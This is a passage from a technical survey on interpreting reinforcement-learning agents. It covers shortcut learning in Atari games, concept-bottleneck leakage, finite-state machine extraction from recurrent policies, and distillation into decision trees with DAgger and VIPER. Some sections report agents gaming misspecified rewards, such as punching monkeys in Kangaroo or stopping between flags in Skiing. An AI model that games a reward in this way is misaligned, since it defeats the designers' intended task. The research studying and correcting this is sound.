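This works because the game makes the enemy's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The linear (Pearson) correlation between them was 99.6%. The rank correlations, which compare only the order of the values, were 99.5% (Spearman) and 96.4% (Kendall). An agent that lines up with the enemy's paddle therefore also lines up with the ball. The researchers think the enemy's paddle is the more reliable guide because the ball flickers on the screen.

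Saliency maps had not revealed this. For deep agents trained with two different algorithms, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects a good player would watch. But a saliency map shows only where the input matters to the network. It would look the same whether the enemy's paddle matters because the agent tries to hit the ball past it or because the agent relies on it instead of the ball.

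To find out, the researchers made the enemy paddle invisible but let it keep playing. The ball was as easy to see as before, but both the deep agents and the SCoBots did no better than random play. Because the missing paddle could confuse a network just by making the screen look unfamiliar, the researchers also tested a version in which the enemy stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. The agents failed in this version too.

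The researchers repaired the SCoBot by deleting the enemy from its list of objects and retraining it. The new agent played ordinary Pong as well as the old one (17.5 points compared with 17.2) and could also play against the invisible enemy. It won points with steep shots that the enemy struggles to reach, so it did not need the enemy's position. Agents given an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball did not rely on the enemy either.

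Researchers drew a hypothesis from the tree and tested it by hiding the paddle. The test confirmed the hypothesis for the SCoBot and extended it to the deep agents, whose reasons nobody could read. The SCoBot was also easier to repair, because a deep agent has no list from which researchers can delete the enemy, although they could retrain it on screens with the paddle erased.

### Rewards that lead agents astray

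In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. But punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points in total than climbing, so the agents stay there and punch. Unlike in the Pong case, the reward does not match the purpose of the game.

Delfosse and colleagues used the SCoBot's concepts to write a better reward. They rewarded the agent for moving up and for moving in the correct direction on each floor, left on some and right on others. The guided SCoBots then completed the level every time, while the deep agents and unguided SCoBots did not. Anyone watching the game could have noticed the punching, so the bottleneck was more useful here for correcting the problem than for finding it.

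Rewards based on readable concepts can still teach an agent the wrong behavior. In Skiing, the player must pass between pairs of flags but is rewarded for this only at the end. The researchers first added a reward for being close to both flags, but the agent learned to stop between them, so they had to add a second reward for speed.

### Testing agents on easier games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for similar failures across many Atari games. They created HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variants made by changing values in the games' memory. Most variants make a game easier or change only its colours. They argue that if people do at least as well on a variant as on the original, an agent that does worse must have learned something other than the intended task.

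The human study used 15 games with one variant each. Each of the 128 recruited players (134 according to the results section) practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variant for another 15. Average scores rose on 13 of the 15 variants. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

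The agents played variants of 17 games without further training. The researchers measured the change in performance as

[(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M is the agent's score on the original game, R is a random agent's score, and M′ and R′ are the scores on the variant. A change of −100% means that the agent does no better than random play. Every type of agent lost performance over the variants as a whole, and SCoBots lost the least, at 20%. The table shows how the scores of three deep agents changed on some of the variants.

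| Variant | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, with all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing, with the player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo, without monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Pong, with an enemy that stops moving | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Star Gunner, with flying enemies held still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

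In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, and two of the three agents mostly failed to get it across even when no car was moving. The Kangaroo scores fit the earlier finding that agents get their points by punching monkeys. But IMPALA, which has a different network and training method, did hardly any worse in Pong, and its average over all the variants was still above the human level.

The comparison with people is somewhat biased against the agents, because the researchers picked the 15 variants partly for how badly most agents did on them. A drop in performance also does not show which shortcut an agent has learned, or whether it failed only because the screen was unfamiliar. Finding the shortcut still takes a readable policy or a more specific test, as in Pong.

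### Why readable inputs reduce shortcuts without removing them

SCoBots lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 variants that people played. Colour changes had very little effect on the object-based agents, because a list of positions stays the same when an object changes colour. A list of objects therefore removes some possible shortcuts, such as colours and backgrounds, before training begins. Changes to how the game works still caused large drops in most cases.

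Making an agent decide through named concepts does not remove shortcuts that consist of those concepts. In Pong, the ball's height and the enemy's height are both named concepts. If the two were always equal, a policy that uses the weighted average w × (ball) + (1 − w) × (enemy) would get the same value for every choice of w. All these policies would earn the same reward, so the reward could not favour the one that uses only the ball's height. Their actions could differ only if someone made the two heights differ.

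A bottleneck makes such a shortcut easier to find and delete, but a person has to look for it and recognize it as a mistake. The mistake was clear in Pong, but in a game where the enemy's position is a good reason for some moves, deleting that concept would also remove a valid part of the strategy.

### Missing concepts and imperfect object data

Delfosse and colleagues took their object data from the games' memory, which is almost free of errors. They also simulated a worse extractor that missed 5% of objects and shifted positions by a few pixels. Scores stayed similar on every game except Kangaroo, but this test used agents that kept their neural network, not the trees. In earlier work, some of the same researchers replaced the memory data at test time with objects found by a network trained without labels, and performance dropped. A learned extractor would also leave part of the decision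 unexplained, since the tree cannot show why the extractor placed a ball at a certain height.

Some important information does not belong to any object. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent must find its way through a maze, but distances between objects do not describe the walls.

Leaving out a concept can make agents perform much worse, as it did in the tag game. In games with two robots on each side, the defenders won 83% of the time with all five types of concept, but only 23% when Zabounidis and colleagues left out the relative positions and orientations of the opponents. With three robots on each side, the win rate fell from 74% to 27%. Designers can see from such a drop that their list of concepts is incomplete, but in other cases a network makes up for a missing concept without anybody noticing.

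### Concept values that carry extra information

Most concept predictors output a number rather than yes or no. If the threshold for "the agent carries the key" is 0.5, then 0.8 and 0.9 both mean yes. But the network could output 0.9 when an enemy is near and 0.8 when none is, and f could learn to use the difference, a problem called concept leakage. A user who reads "carries the key: yes" would then miss the reason for the action.

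Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this leakage with images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to output two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that contained neither digit. They then froze it and trained a second network to predict from those two outputs whether the digit was odd or even. The true concept values were "no" for every image, so the second network should have been right only 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The outputs vary with how much an image looks like a 4 or a 5, so they carry information about which digit it is. Leakage therefore occurs even when the concept predictor never trains on the task.

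When the two parts train together, leakage can be almost complete. In another experiment, the label was positive if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the bottleneck had outputs for only two of them. The missing concept therefore determined the label whenever the other two differed. A model given only the true values of those two could reach an AUC (the probability of ranking a positive case above a negative one) of at most 0.875, but the network reached 0.999. Each of its two outputs also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75.

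Users cannot detect leakage from accuracy alone because leakage tends to raise accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helps it predict that a person is male. Researchers therefore measure leakage separately. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. In the digit experiment, this is 69% − 50% = 19 percentage points. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains models on shuffled concept labels, which carry no information about the image. A model that still predicts well must be using its concept outputs to carry other information.

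One remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before f uses it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised way to limit the information that passes through the concepts. Rounding helps, but ten yes-or-no concepts can still distinguish up to 1,024 groups of inputs. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digit images than one might expect.

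These experiments used images and artificial data rather than agents, so they show that leakage is a risk but not how often it occurs in reinforcement learning. The risk also depends on the design. Joint training lets an agent's reward directly influence the concept outputs. LICORICE weakens that influence by freezing g while it trains f, but the digit experiment shows that freezing does not always prevent leakage. SCoBots are better protected as long as they take object positions from the game's memory, because training does not affect those positions and fixed formulas compute the relations.

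### Side channels and the case for leakage

Designers can also deliberately let an agent use information beyond its named concepts. In a second version of the tag agent, Zabounidis and colleagues left out the positions and orientations but added a residual, a set of unnamed activations that people cannot interpret and that pass from the observation to the action alongside the concepts. They partly decorrelated the residual from the concepts so that it would carry other information. Adding it raised the average win rate from 23% to 51%, though with a standard deviation of 35 points between training runs.

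The drawback became clear when the researchers moved the policies to real robots, which move differently from the simulated ones. They compared win rates over 20 games before and after a program corrected every wrong concept value.

| Agent | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| All concepts, no residual | 25% | 95% |
| Some concepts and a residual | 10% | 0% |
| No concepts | 35% | not possible |

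Correcting concepts restored the performance of the agent without a residual, but not of the agent with one. The residual may not be the only cause, because the agent with the residual also lacked the two most important concepts. When the researchers corrected only the other three concepts in the agent without a residual, it won just 20% of its games. Whatever the cause, people cannot correct errors in the residual, because those errors don't correspond to named concepts.

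*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete in practice. On this view, leakage is benign if the extra information stays separate from the part of the representation that a user changes when correcting a concept. To encourage this separation, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that trains the model to give the right answer when the true concept values replace the ones it predicted.

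He tested this on a task of naming bird species with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed activations was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a strict bottleneck, and it predicted the concepts almost equally well. Correcting its concepts improved its answers. On average, 4.3 of its five most important inputs for each species were also among the strict model's top five, about the same overlap as between two strict models. Without the added loss, the overlap was only 2.0, and Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that some leaky models then stop responding to corrections.

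Correcting a concept usually leaves the residual unchanged, so the two may contradict each other. The model in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026) learns how the residual varies with the concepts and adjusts it to match the correction. If a residual activation usually rises by 0.5 when a concept rises by 1, then correcting the concept from 0 to 1 also raises that activation by 0.5.

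Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict bottleneck with the same incomplete concepts explains no more while making many more mistakes. This argument is good when users mainly want accurate answers that they can correct, but weaker when they want to rule out a shortcut. He considers worries about shortcuts legitimate but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general, although they are central for an agent. Deleting the enemy from the SCoBot's list repaired its play in Pong because the agent had no other way to locate the enemy. With a side channel from the screen, it could have kept following the enemy's paddle while its named concepts referred only to the ball.

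## Converting an agent's memory into a finite-state machine

A recurrent agent's action depends on its current observation and its hidden state, a continuous vector that serves as its memory. Rules about the current observation alone cannot describe such a policy. For example, the corridor agent sees its cell but not whether it carries the key. The hidden state holds the missing information, but its entries have no assigned meaning, and it rarely takes exactly the same value twice. Researchers therefore try to replace it with a limited number of discrete memory states, which turns the policy into a finite-state machine that people can draw and follow.

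### Moore machines

A Moore machine has a finite set of states, a start state, a finite set of observation symbols, and one action for each state. Its transition function gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. At each step, the machine reads a symbol, moves to the next state, and takes that state's action.

Suppose the corridor agent also has to take a third action, "open", once it reaches the door with the key. A machine with three states can then solve the task, starting in the state "Fetch":

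| State | Action | Next state if it sees the left cell | Middle cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | go left | Carry | Fetch | Fetch |
| Carry | go right | Carry | Carry | Unlock |
| Unlock | open | never occurs | never occurs | never occurs |

The agent sees the middle cell, stays in Fetch and goes left. It sees the left cell, where it picks up the key, so it switches to Carry and goes right. It then sees the middle cell again, but stays in Carry and keeps going right. When it sees the right cell, it switches to Unlock. The last row is empty because opening the door ends the episode.

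### Quantised bottleneck insertion

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, showed how to extract a Moore machine from a trained recurrent policy. The policy's network first turns the observation into a feature vector f, then combines f with the old hidden state to compute the new hidden state h, which determines the action. The method has six steps:

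1. Run the trained agent and save f and h at every step. For Atari games, the researchers let the agent play normally for a random number of steps and then mixed in random actions 30% of the time, to get more varied data.
2. Train one autoencoder on the feature vectors and another on the hidden states. Each computes D(round(E(x))), where E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and rounding sets every entry of the code to −1, 0 or 1.
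3. Insert both autoencoders into the network, so that all features and all memory must pass through the discrete codes.
4. If the agent's score drops, fine-tune the new network to reproduce the original network's action probabilities.
5. Run the new network and record every transition. Each distinct memory code becomes a state of the machine, and each distinct feature code becomes an observation symbol.
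6. Minimise the machine, which means finding an equivalent one with fewer states.

Rounding makes training difficult because a small change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The researchers used a straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding when it computes gradients. They also replaced the tanh function at the end of the encoder with 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x). This function is flat at zero, so an entry can settle there more easily than with tanh, which is steepest at zero.

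A memory code with 64 three-valued entries has 3⁶⁴ possible values, or about 3 × 10³⁰, but in most games only a few hundred to a few thousand occurred in play. Minimisation reduces this number further by merging two states if they have the same action and no sequence of observations would lead them to different actions later. It also merges symbols that always have the same effect. Most combinations of state and symbol never occur in the recorded play, so the transition table has many gaps. The algorithm may fill a gap in whatever way allows a merge.

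### Tests with known answers

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. In one set of tasks, the environment switches between four modes, and the agent has to name the current mode at every step. The three versions need different kinds of memory:

- **Amnesia:** every observation reveals the mode, so the agent needs no memory.
- **Blind:** observations reveal nothing, but the modes follow a fixed schedule, so the agent has to count steps.
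- **Tracker:** an observation reveals the mode only when the mode has just changed, so the agent has to look at the right moments, remember the mode and count.

The researchers tested four combinations of code sizes on each version. In 11 of the 12 cases, the minimised machine matched the known one exactly, with 4 states for Amnesia and 10 for each of the others. In the remaining case, Tracker with the smallest codes, the machine had 50 states and was right 98% of the time.

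They also trained networks to accept or reject strings of zeros and ones according to seven standard grammars. The method recovered the known machine for all but one grammar, which the network itself had not learned perfectly. Code size mattered here too. One grammar accepts strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, which takes four states to check. A memory code with 16 entries produced those four states, but one with 8 entries produced 115 states and 96% accuracy. A surprisingly large machine may therefore reflect a poor code rather than a complicated policy.

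### Small machines for Atari games

For six Atari games, nobody knew what the machines should look like. The table gives the results for memory codes with 64 entries and feature codes with 400.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimising | States after | Symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 | 33 | 1 |
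| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 2,621 | 14 | 119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 415 | 1,888 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,235 | 1,625 | 12 | 29 |

The machines for Breakout and Space Invaders lost much of the score because the autoencoders reconstructed some rare situations badly. After clearing the first wall in Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue, but the machine never pressed it and the game timed out. Such steps are a tiny share of all steps, so average fidelity could be high despite the error.

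Koul and colleagues interpreted the machines by how they use memory. The Pong machine has one state for each of the three available actions, and each of its 10 symbols always leads to the same state, whatever the current state is, so the current observation seems to determine the action without any memory. The Bowling and Freeway machines have only one symbol, so their policies are open-loop, meaning that the actions don't depend on what is on the screen. The Freeway agent always moves up, while the Bowling agent plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop, which is hard to notice by watching the game.

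### How minimisation loses meaning

Three years later, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), two of whom had worked on the original machines, re-examined them in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They found that minimisation preserves what a machine does but merges situations that people see as different, leaving states with no clear meaning. In Ms. Pac-Man, a single state of the minimised machine covered a scene early in the game, one with a ghost right next to Pac-Man, one with no threat nearby, and one near the end with few rewards left.

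Minimisation can even make a policy look as if it reacts to the screen when it does not. Suppose an agent repeats a loop of four states with the actions left, left, right, right, and the four screens it sees along the way have the symbols a, b, c and d. Each state has only ever been followed by one symbol, so the other entries in its row are gaps, and the algorithm can merge the two "left" states into L and the two "right" states into R. In the new machine, a and d always lead to L, while b and c always lead to R. Both machines reproduce the recording exactly, but the new one appears to choose its action from the screen, without memory, whereas the original appears to play a fixed sequence regardless of the screen.

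Something similar probably happened in Pong. With the smaller codes that Danesh and colleagues tested, the machine had 383 states, none of which branched. Minimising it gave three states, all of which branched. The small Pong machine is therefore weak evidence that the network reacts to the screen or that it works without memory.

### Decision points and functional pruning

Danesh and colleagues instead started from the full machine and simplified only the drawing, with four reductions:

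- **Sequences:** a chain of states without branches becomes one arrow, labelled with its length.
- **Loops:** a loop that the agent goes round only once per visit becomes part of the chain, because leaving it involves no choice.
- **Parallel arrows:** several symbols that lead from one state to the same next state share one arrow.
- **Start and end:** periods in which actions have no effect, such as the opening seconds of a game, become one arrow. A person marks where these periods begin and end.

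The remaining states are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. One machine for Bowling had 630 states but only five decision points.

To find out what triggers a choice, the researchers compared two observations that had led to different branches. They used integrated gradients, the method applied earlier to the CoinRun agent, with one observation as the baseline for the other. This gives each pixel a share of the difference between the two feature codes. In Pong, a machine with larger codes had one decision point, which the agent reached once per point played, with three possible loops leading from it. The two screens looked almost identical, with differences around the ball and the tips of the paddles. The machine branched on the ball's starting position, which differs very slightly between odd and even rounds.

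The choice did not seem to serve any purpose, so the researchers tested whether the machine needed it. Their method, functional pruning, works as follows:

1. Run the machine several times and count how often it takes each branch.
2. At a decision point, remove the least used branch. Whenever the machine would have taken it, send it down the most used branch instead.
3. Play the game again. If the score falls by more than a set tolerance, restore the branch.
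4. Continue with the next branch and the next decision point.

In Pong, only one of the three loops remained, and the agent still won every point. Danesh and colleagues compare the original policy to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even. The driver uses the temperature but could ignore it without ending up on a worse route.

The table shows the results for the smaller of two code sizes tested on each task.

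| Task | Decision points, full machine | After pruning | In the minimised machine | Score, full machine | Score after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 0 | 0 | 19 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 4 | 0 | 8 | 404 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 43 | 0 | 21 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Pong | 0 | 0 | 3 | 21 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 46 | 0 | 16 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 30 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
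| CartPole | 6 | 2 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 9 | 2 | 3 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 | 184 | 41 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

In all seven Atari games, the researchers could remove every branch that depended on the screen without losing any points, leaving a fixed sequence of actions. The same was true of agents trained with R2D2, a stronger algorithm, including one that scored 381,000 in Seaquest.

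Observations mattered in the last three tasks, which are control problems with some randomness. The pruned CartPole machine mainly alternates between a state that pushes the cart left and one that pushes it right. It switches from left to right once the pole's velocity passes a threshold, a sensible way to slow the pole. In Acrobot, the agent must swing a two-link arm upwards, and its machine reverses the torque when a link can rise no further. The Lunar Lander machine kept 184 of its 195 decision points. The distance to the ground was usually the most important feature at these points, but with nearly 1,400 states, the machine is far too large to describe as a whole.

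### What the open-loop finding means

Saliency maps, which earlier work used to analyse Atari agents, can mislead viewers about what an agent uses. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers' own maps highlighted a place where Pac-Man appeared in only one of two screens and, more faintly, a place where a ghost was. The score did not fall when the machine ignored the difference between the screens, so the ghost served at most as a landmark in a memorised route, though a viewer would naturally conclude that the agent was avoiding it. Saliency maps also failed to reveal that the Pong agents relied on the enemy's paddle.

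Danesh and colleagues conclude that observations had no strategic role in these policies, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. The games were deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same result, and a Moore machine always takes the same action in the same state. Each machine played the same episode every time, so a recording of its actions would have earned the same score even if the network had used the ball's position to choose every action. The researchers acknowledge that every deterministic game has some open-loop solution, but argue that a network doesn't have to learn one.

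Fine memory codes also make decision points rare. If nearly every step of an episode gets its own code, few states occur twice, and a state that occurs only once cannot branch. Pruning shows that the agent did not need the screen in that game. Researchers would have to change the screen and check whether the agent's actions change to find out whether it uses the screen anyway. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the enemy's paddle in Pong, their agents failed, so those agents did use the screen. They were different agents from the pruned one, so the two findings do not conflict.

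Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, make a similar point with a physical system. Their agent spins a cylinder in flowing water to increase or reduce the drag on it. When its input included a live map of the flow, the agent learned to increase drag by 25.5%. Replaying its recorded actions without observations still increased drag by 23.2%, even though the flow is chaotic. But agents trained without the map increased drag by only 1.8% on average. Observations can thus be essential for learning a behaviour that the agent can later repeat blindly. Terpin and D'Andrea also warn that feedback may still play a part while the agent acts, even when average results are similar.

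### Adding randomness

Fixed sequences of actions stop working once the game becomes unpredictable. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues showed this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of actions and repeats it. They compared it with a DQN in ordinary games and in games with "sticky actions", which repeat the agent's previous action 25% of the time instead of carrying out the new one. In Space Invaders, sticky actions reduced the Brute's score from 1,432 to 148, while the DQN's hardly changed (673 and 687). The results were similar in the other four games they tested.

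Training with sticky actions encouraged the DQNs in this comparison to learn to react, but training without randomness may not. Machado and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks evolved to play deterministic Atari games did significantly worse under several mild forms of randomness. The open-loop finding is therefore best understood as applying to agents trained and tested in deterministic games.

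Danesh and colleagues also tried their method on Atari games with randomness, but the machines were no longer easy to analyse. Episodes shared some states, but most states occurred in only one episode. The quantisation may be too fine, giving different codes to situations that the network treats alike. Alternatively, the network may have stored many action sequences and may select whichever best fits the current screen. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right. Testing the network on slightly altered versions of the same screen might help to distinguish them, because a network that had learned a general rule should change its action only when the alteration matters for the game.

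### Choosing the number of memory states

Later researchers have reused Koul and colleagues' method for other purposes. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) applies it to an agent whose neural network decides when to switch between short, readable programs. Shorter codes give simpler machines but reduce performance more. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) uses the method to find policies that work even if the model of the environment is somewhat wrong.

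Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out three weaknesses of the quantised codes. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the code, memory updates cannot be random, and the straight-through estimator gives biased gradients. In their method, the user chooses the number of memory states in advance. A student network learns to imitate the agent's actions and outputs a probability for each memory state at each step. After training, the researchers feed it every combination of memory state and observation and record the resulting action and next-state probabilities in a table.

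In this kind of machine, called a finite-state controller, the action depends on both the memory state and the current observation. The corridor agent would need only two memory states, "no key" and "key", because it could decide when to open the door by seeing it.

The environments are also finite and fully specified, so a program can combine the controller with the environment and calculate the controller's expected return. For the original network, researchers can only estimate the return by simulation. The table compares the networks with controllers with three memory states and with SAYNT, a planning program that searches for a controller directly. For the last two tasks, the value is the probability of reaching a target.

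| Task | Network (estimated) | Extracted controller | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 8.86 | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| Rocks | −48.17 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| Network (larger version) | −12.56 | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| Evade | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Drone | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Three memory states were enough to keep most of the networks' performance, even in tasks with randomness. But a three-state controller can be hard to read. In Evade, which has about 158,000 possible observations, its table can have up to 474,000 rows. People would still need short rules for how the action depends on the observation, as they do for policies without memory.

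Some policies also need more memory than a small controller has. Hudák and colleagues trained agents to handle families of environments whose rules differ. In one task, the gap between the agent and its controller widened as the agent improved. When the researchers gave the student network continuous memory, it matched the agent, so the limit on memory states had caused the gap.

### From the machine back to the network

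Milani and colleagues object to treating an extracted finite-state machine as equivalent to the agent, as work in this area often does. They argue that the agent only acts as if it followed the machine, and does not work that way internally. Even the claim that the two always act alike is hard to establish, because tests cover a limited number of episodes.

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers to do arithmetic by reading and writing symbols on a grid. The controllers learned by imitating an expert program's visible actions, not from rewards. To extract a finite-state machine, the researchers linked hidden states within a distance ε of each other, and each connected group became a state of the machine. At first, the same symbol could lead from one state to several others, so they merged states until it led to only one.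 If the merging ran into an inconsistency, they halved ε and started again.

The training examples for binary addition had at most three digits. The researchers constructed a faulty machine that matches the expert on all inputs this short but stops too early on longer ones. It needs 14 states, compared with the expert's 11, so a wrong machine can be almost as simple as the right one. They also proved that no general procedure can determine, for any two such machines, how long the test inputs must be for agreement to guarantee that the machines are equivalent.

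They therefore proved, with arguments generated by GPT-6 Astra, that the extracted machines add and multiply numbers of any length correctly. Extending this proof to the neural controller requires assuming that no further run would change the extracted machine. In one case, the machine stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, which supports the assumption but does not prove it. An Atari agent poses a further problem because there is no known correct program to compare its machine with.

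## Copying a policy into a decision tree or IF-THEN rules

Even a controller with three memory states can need a table of several hundred thousand rows to specify how its actions depend on the current observation. A decision tree is often much shorter. Each internal node tests one feature of the state against a threshold, such as whether a pole leans more than two degrees to the right, and each leaf names an action. Each path from the root to a leaf is an IF-THEN rule whose conditions are the tests on that path. A tree for the corridor agent needs only one test, which sends the agent right if it carries the key and left otherwise.

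Researchers usually fit the tree with CART, a 1984 algorithm that starts with all the examples in one group and repeatedly splits groups at the threshold that best separates the actions. Each example is a state labeled with the action chosen by the trained agent, called the teacher. The teacher can label any state, so how well the tree copies it depends largely on which states the researchers have it label.

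### Why recordings of the teacher are not enough

The simplest method is to record the teacher's play and fit the student to the recorded states and actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this can fail badly. Suppose that an episode lasts T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the student picks a different action from the teacher in a share ε of the states the teacher visits. The chance that the student makes a mistake at some point in an episode is then at most Tε. After its first mistake, it may be in a state that the teacher never visited, for which it has no examples, and it may pay the full cost at every remaining step. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

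T × Tε = T²ε.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, this bound is 10, whereas isolated mistakes would add a loss of only 0.1. In some tasks the loss does grow this fast, so no better guarantee holds in general.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Let the teacher play, record the states and its actions, and fit a first student.
2. Let the student play and record the states it visits.
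3. Ask the teacher which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and fit a new student.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the student that does best in validation.

The student gets examples from the states its own mistakes lead to. In the corridor, a recording of the teacher never shows the agent at the locked door without the key. But if an early version of the student walks there, the teacher supplies the missing example, "go left".

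DAgger's guarantee depends on how much reward a single mistake can lose. Let u be the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over afterwards, and let ε be the error rate of the best available student on all the states collected. After enough rounds, one of DAgger's students earns at most about uTε less reward than the teacher. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and this bound grows with T instead of T². But u can be as large as T when one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, and the bound then grows with T² again. In experiments with a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier imitation methods.

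DAgger also needs a teacher that can keep labelling new states. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, propose a method for cases where only a fixed set of recordings exists. They fit a linear policy to the teacher's action probabilities. Because such a simple student can't copy everything, they use the teacher's advantages to give more weight to decisions that affect the return. In their example, financial trading, buying or not buying usually makes little difference, but a few large price changes account for most of the profit, so the student should copy the teacher at those moments.

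### VIPER

VIPER, the method that Delfosse and colleagues used to turn their SCoBots into trees, combines a similar weighting with DAgger. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed it for teachers that provide Q values, such as DQNs. It works as follows:

1. Let the current student play several episodes. In the first round, the teacher plays instead.
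2. Label each visited state with the teacher's action and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new data set from these examples, choosing each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a), where V and Q are the teacher's values.
4. Fit a decision tree to the new data set with CART.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

The weight in step 3 is the return the agent would lose by taking the worst action. In the corridor, it is 1.54 at the start and 1.9 in the middle with the key. A state where every action is equally good has a weight of zero, so VIPER drops it and the tree uses no nodes for it.

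When a teacher provides only action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its Q value. The weight then measures how strongly the teacher prefers some actions to others, which may differ from how much the choice of action affects the return.

The weighting made the trees much smaller. The table shows how many nodes each method needed to reach a given score in Atari Pong, where the maximum score is 21.

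| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

### A student with fewer errors that earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues also give an example in which counting errors selects the wrong student. When the horizon is 30 steps and their constant α is 0.5, the example has a row of 19 squares, numbered −9 to 9. The agent starts at square 0 and can move left or right. At square −8 it can also go down, which earns 30. Reaching square 9 earns 29.5. The episode ends after either reward, or without one if the agent walks off the left end or tries to go down from any other square.

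The teacher walks left to square −8 and goes down. Suppose that only two students are available, one that always goes left and one that always goes right:

| Student | Decisions | Disagreements with the teacher | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 10 | 9 | 29.5 |

The first student makes its only mistake at square −8, where walking past the way down loses the whole reward of 30. The second student goes the wrong way nine times. The first eight mistakes lose no reward because the teacher would still have time to turn round and collect the 30, and the ninth loses 0.5.

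VIPER's weights do not solve this problem. They depend on the worst action rather than the one the student takes, and the worst action at almost every square is trying to go down. Every square from −8 to 8 therefore has a weight of 30, and the student that goes left still has the lower weighted error count. VIPER's final step would pick the better student only if it compared the students' returns. The advantage of using the worst action is that the weights do not depend on the student, so researchers can apply them by resampling the data and then fit the tree with standard software.

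### How much return a disagreement can cost

An exact formula links disagreements to lost return. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, proves it in the following form and credits it to Kakade and Langford. Let the teacher play an episode with states sₜ, actions aₜ and rewards rₜ, and let V, Q and A be the values and advantages of the student. The student's expected return from the same starting state is V(s₀). In the sum

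Σₜ γᵗ [γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)],

everything cancels except −V(s₀). The difference between the two returns is therefore

J(teacher) − J(student) = E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ − V(s₀)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))].

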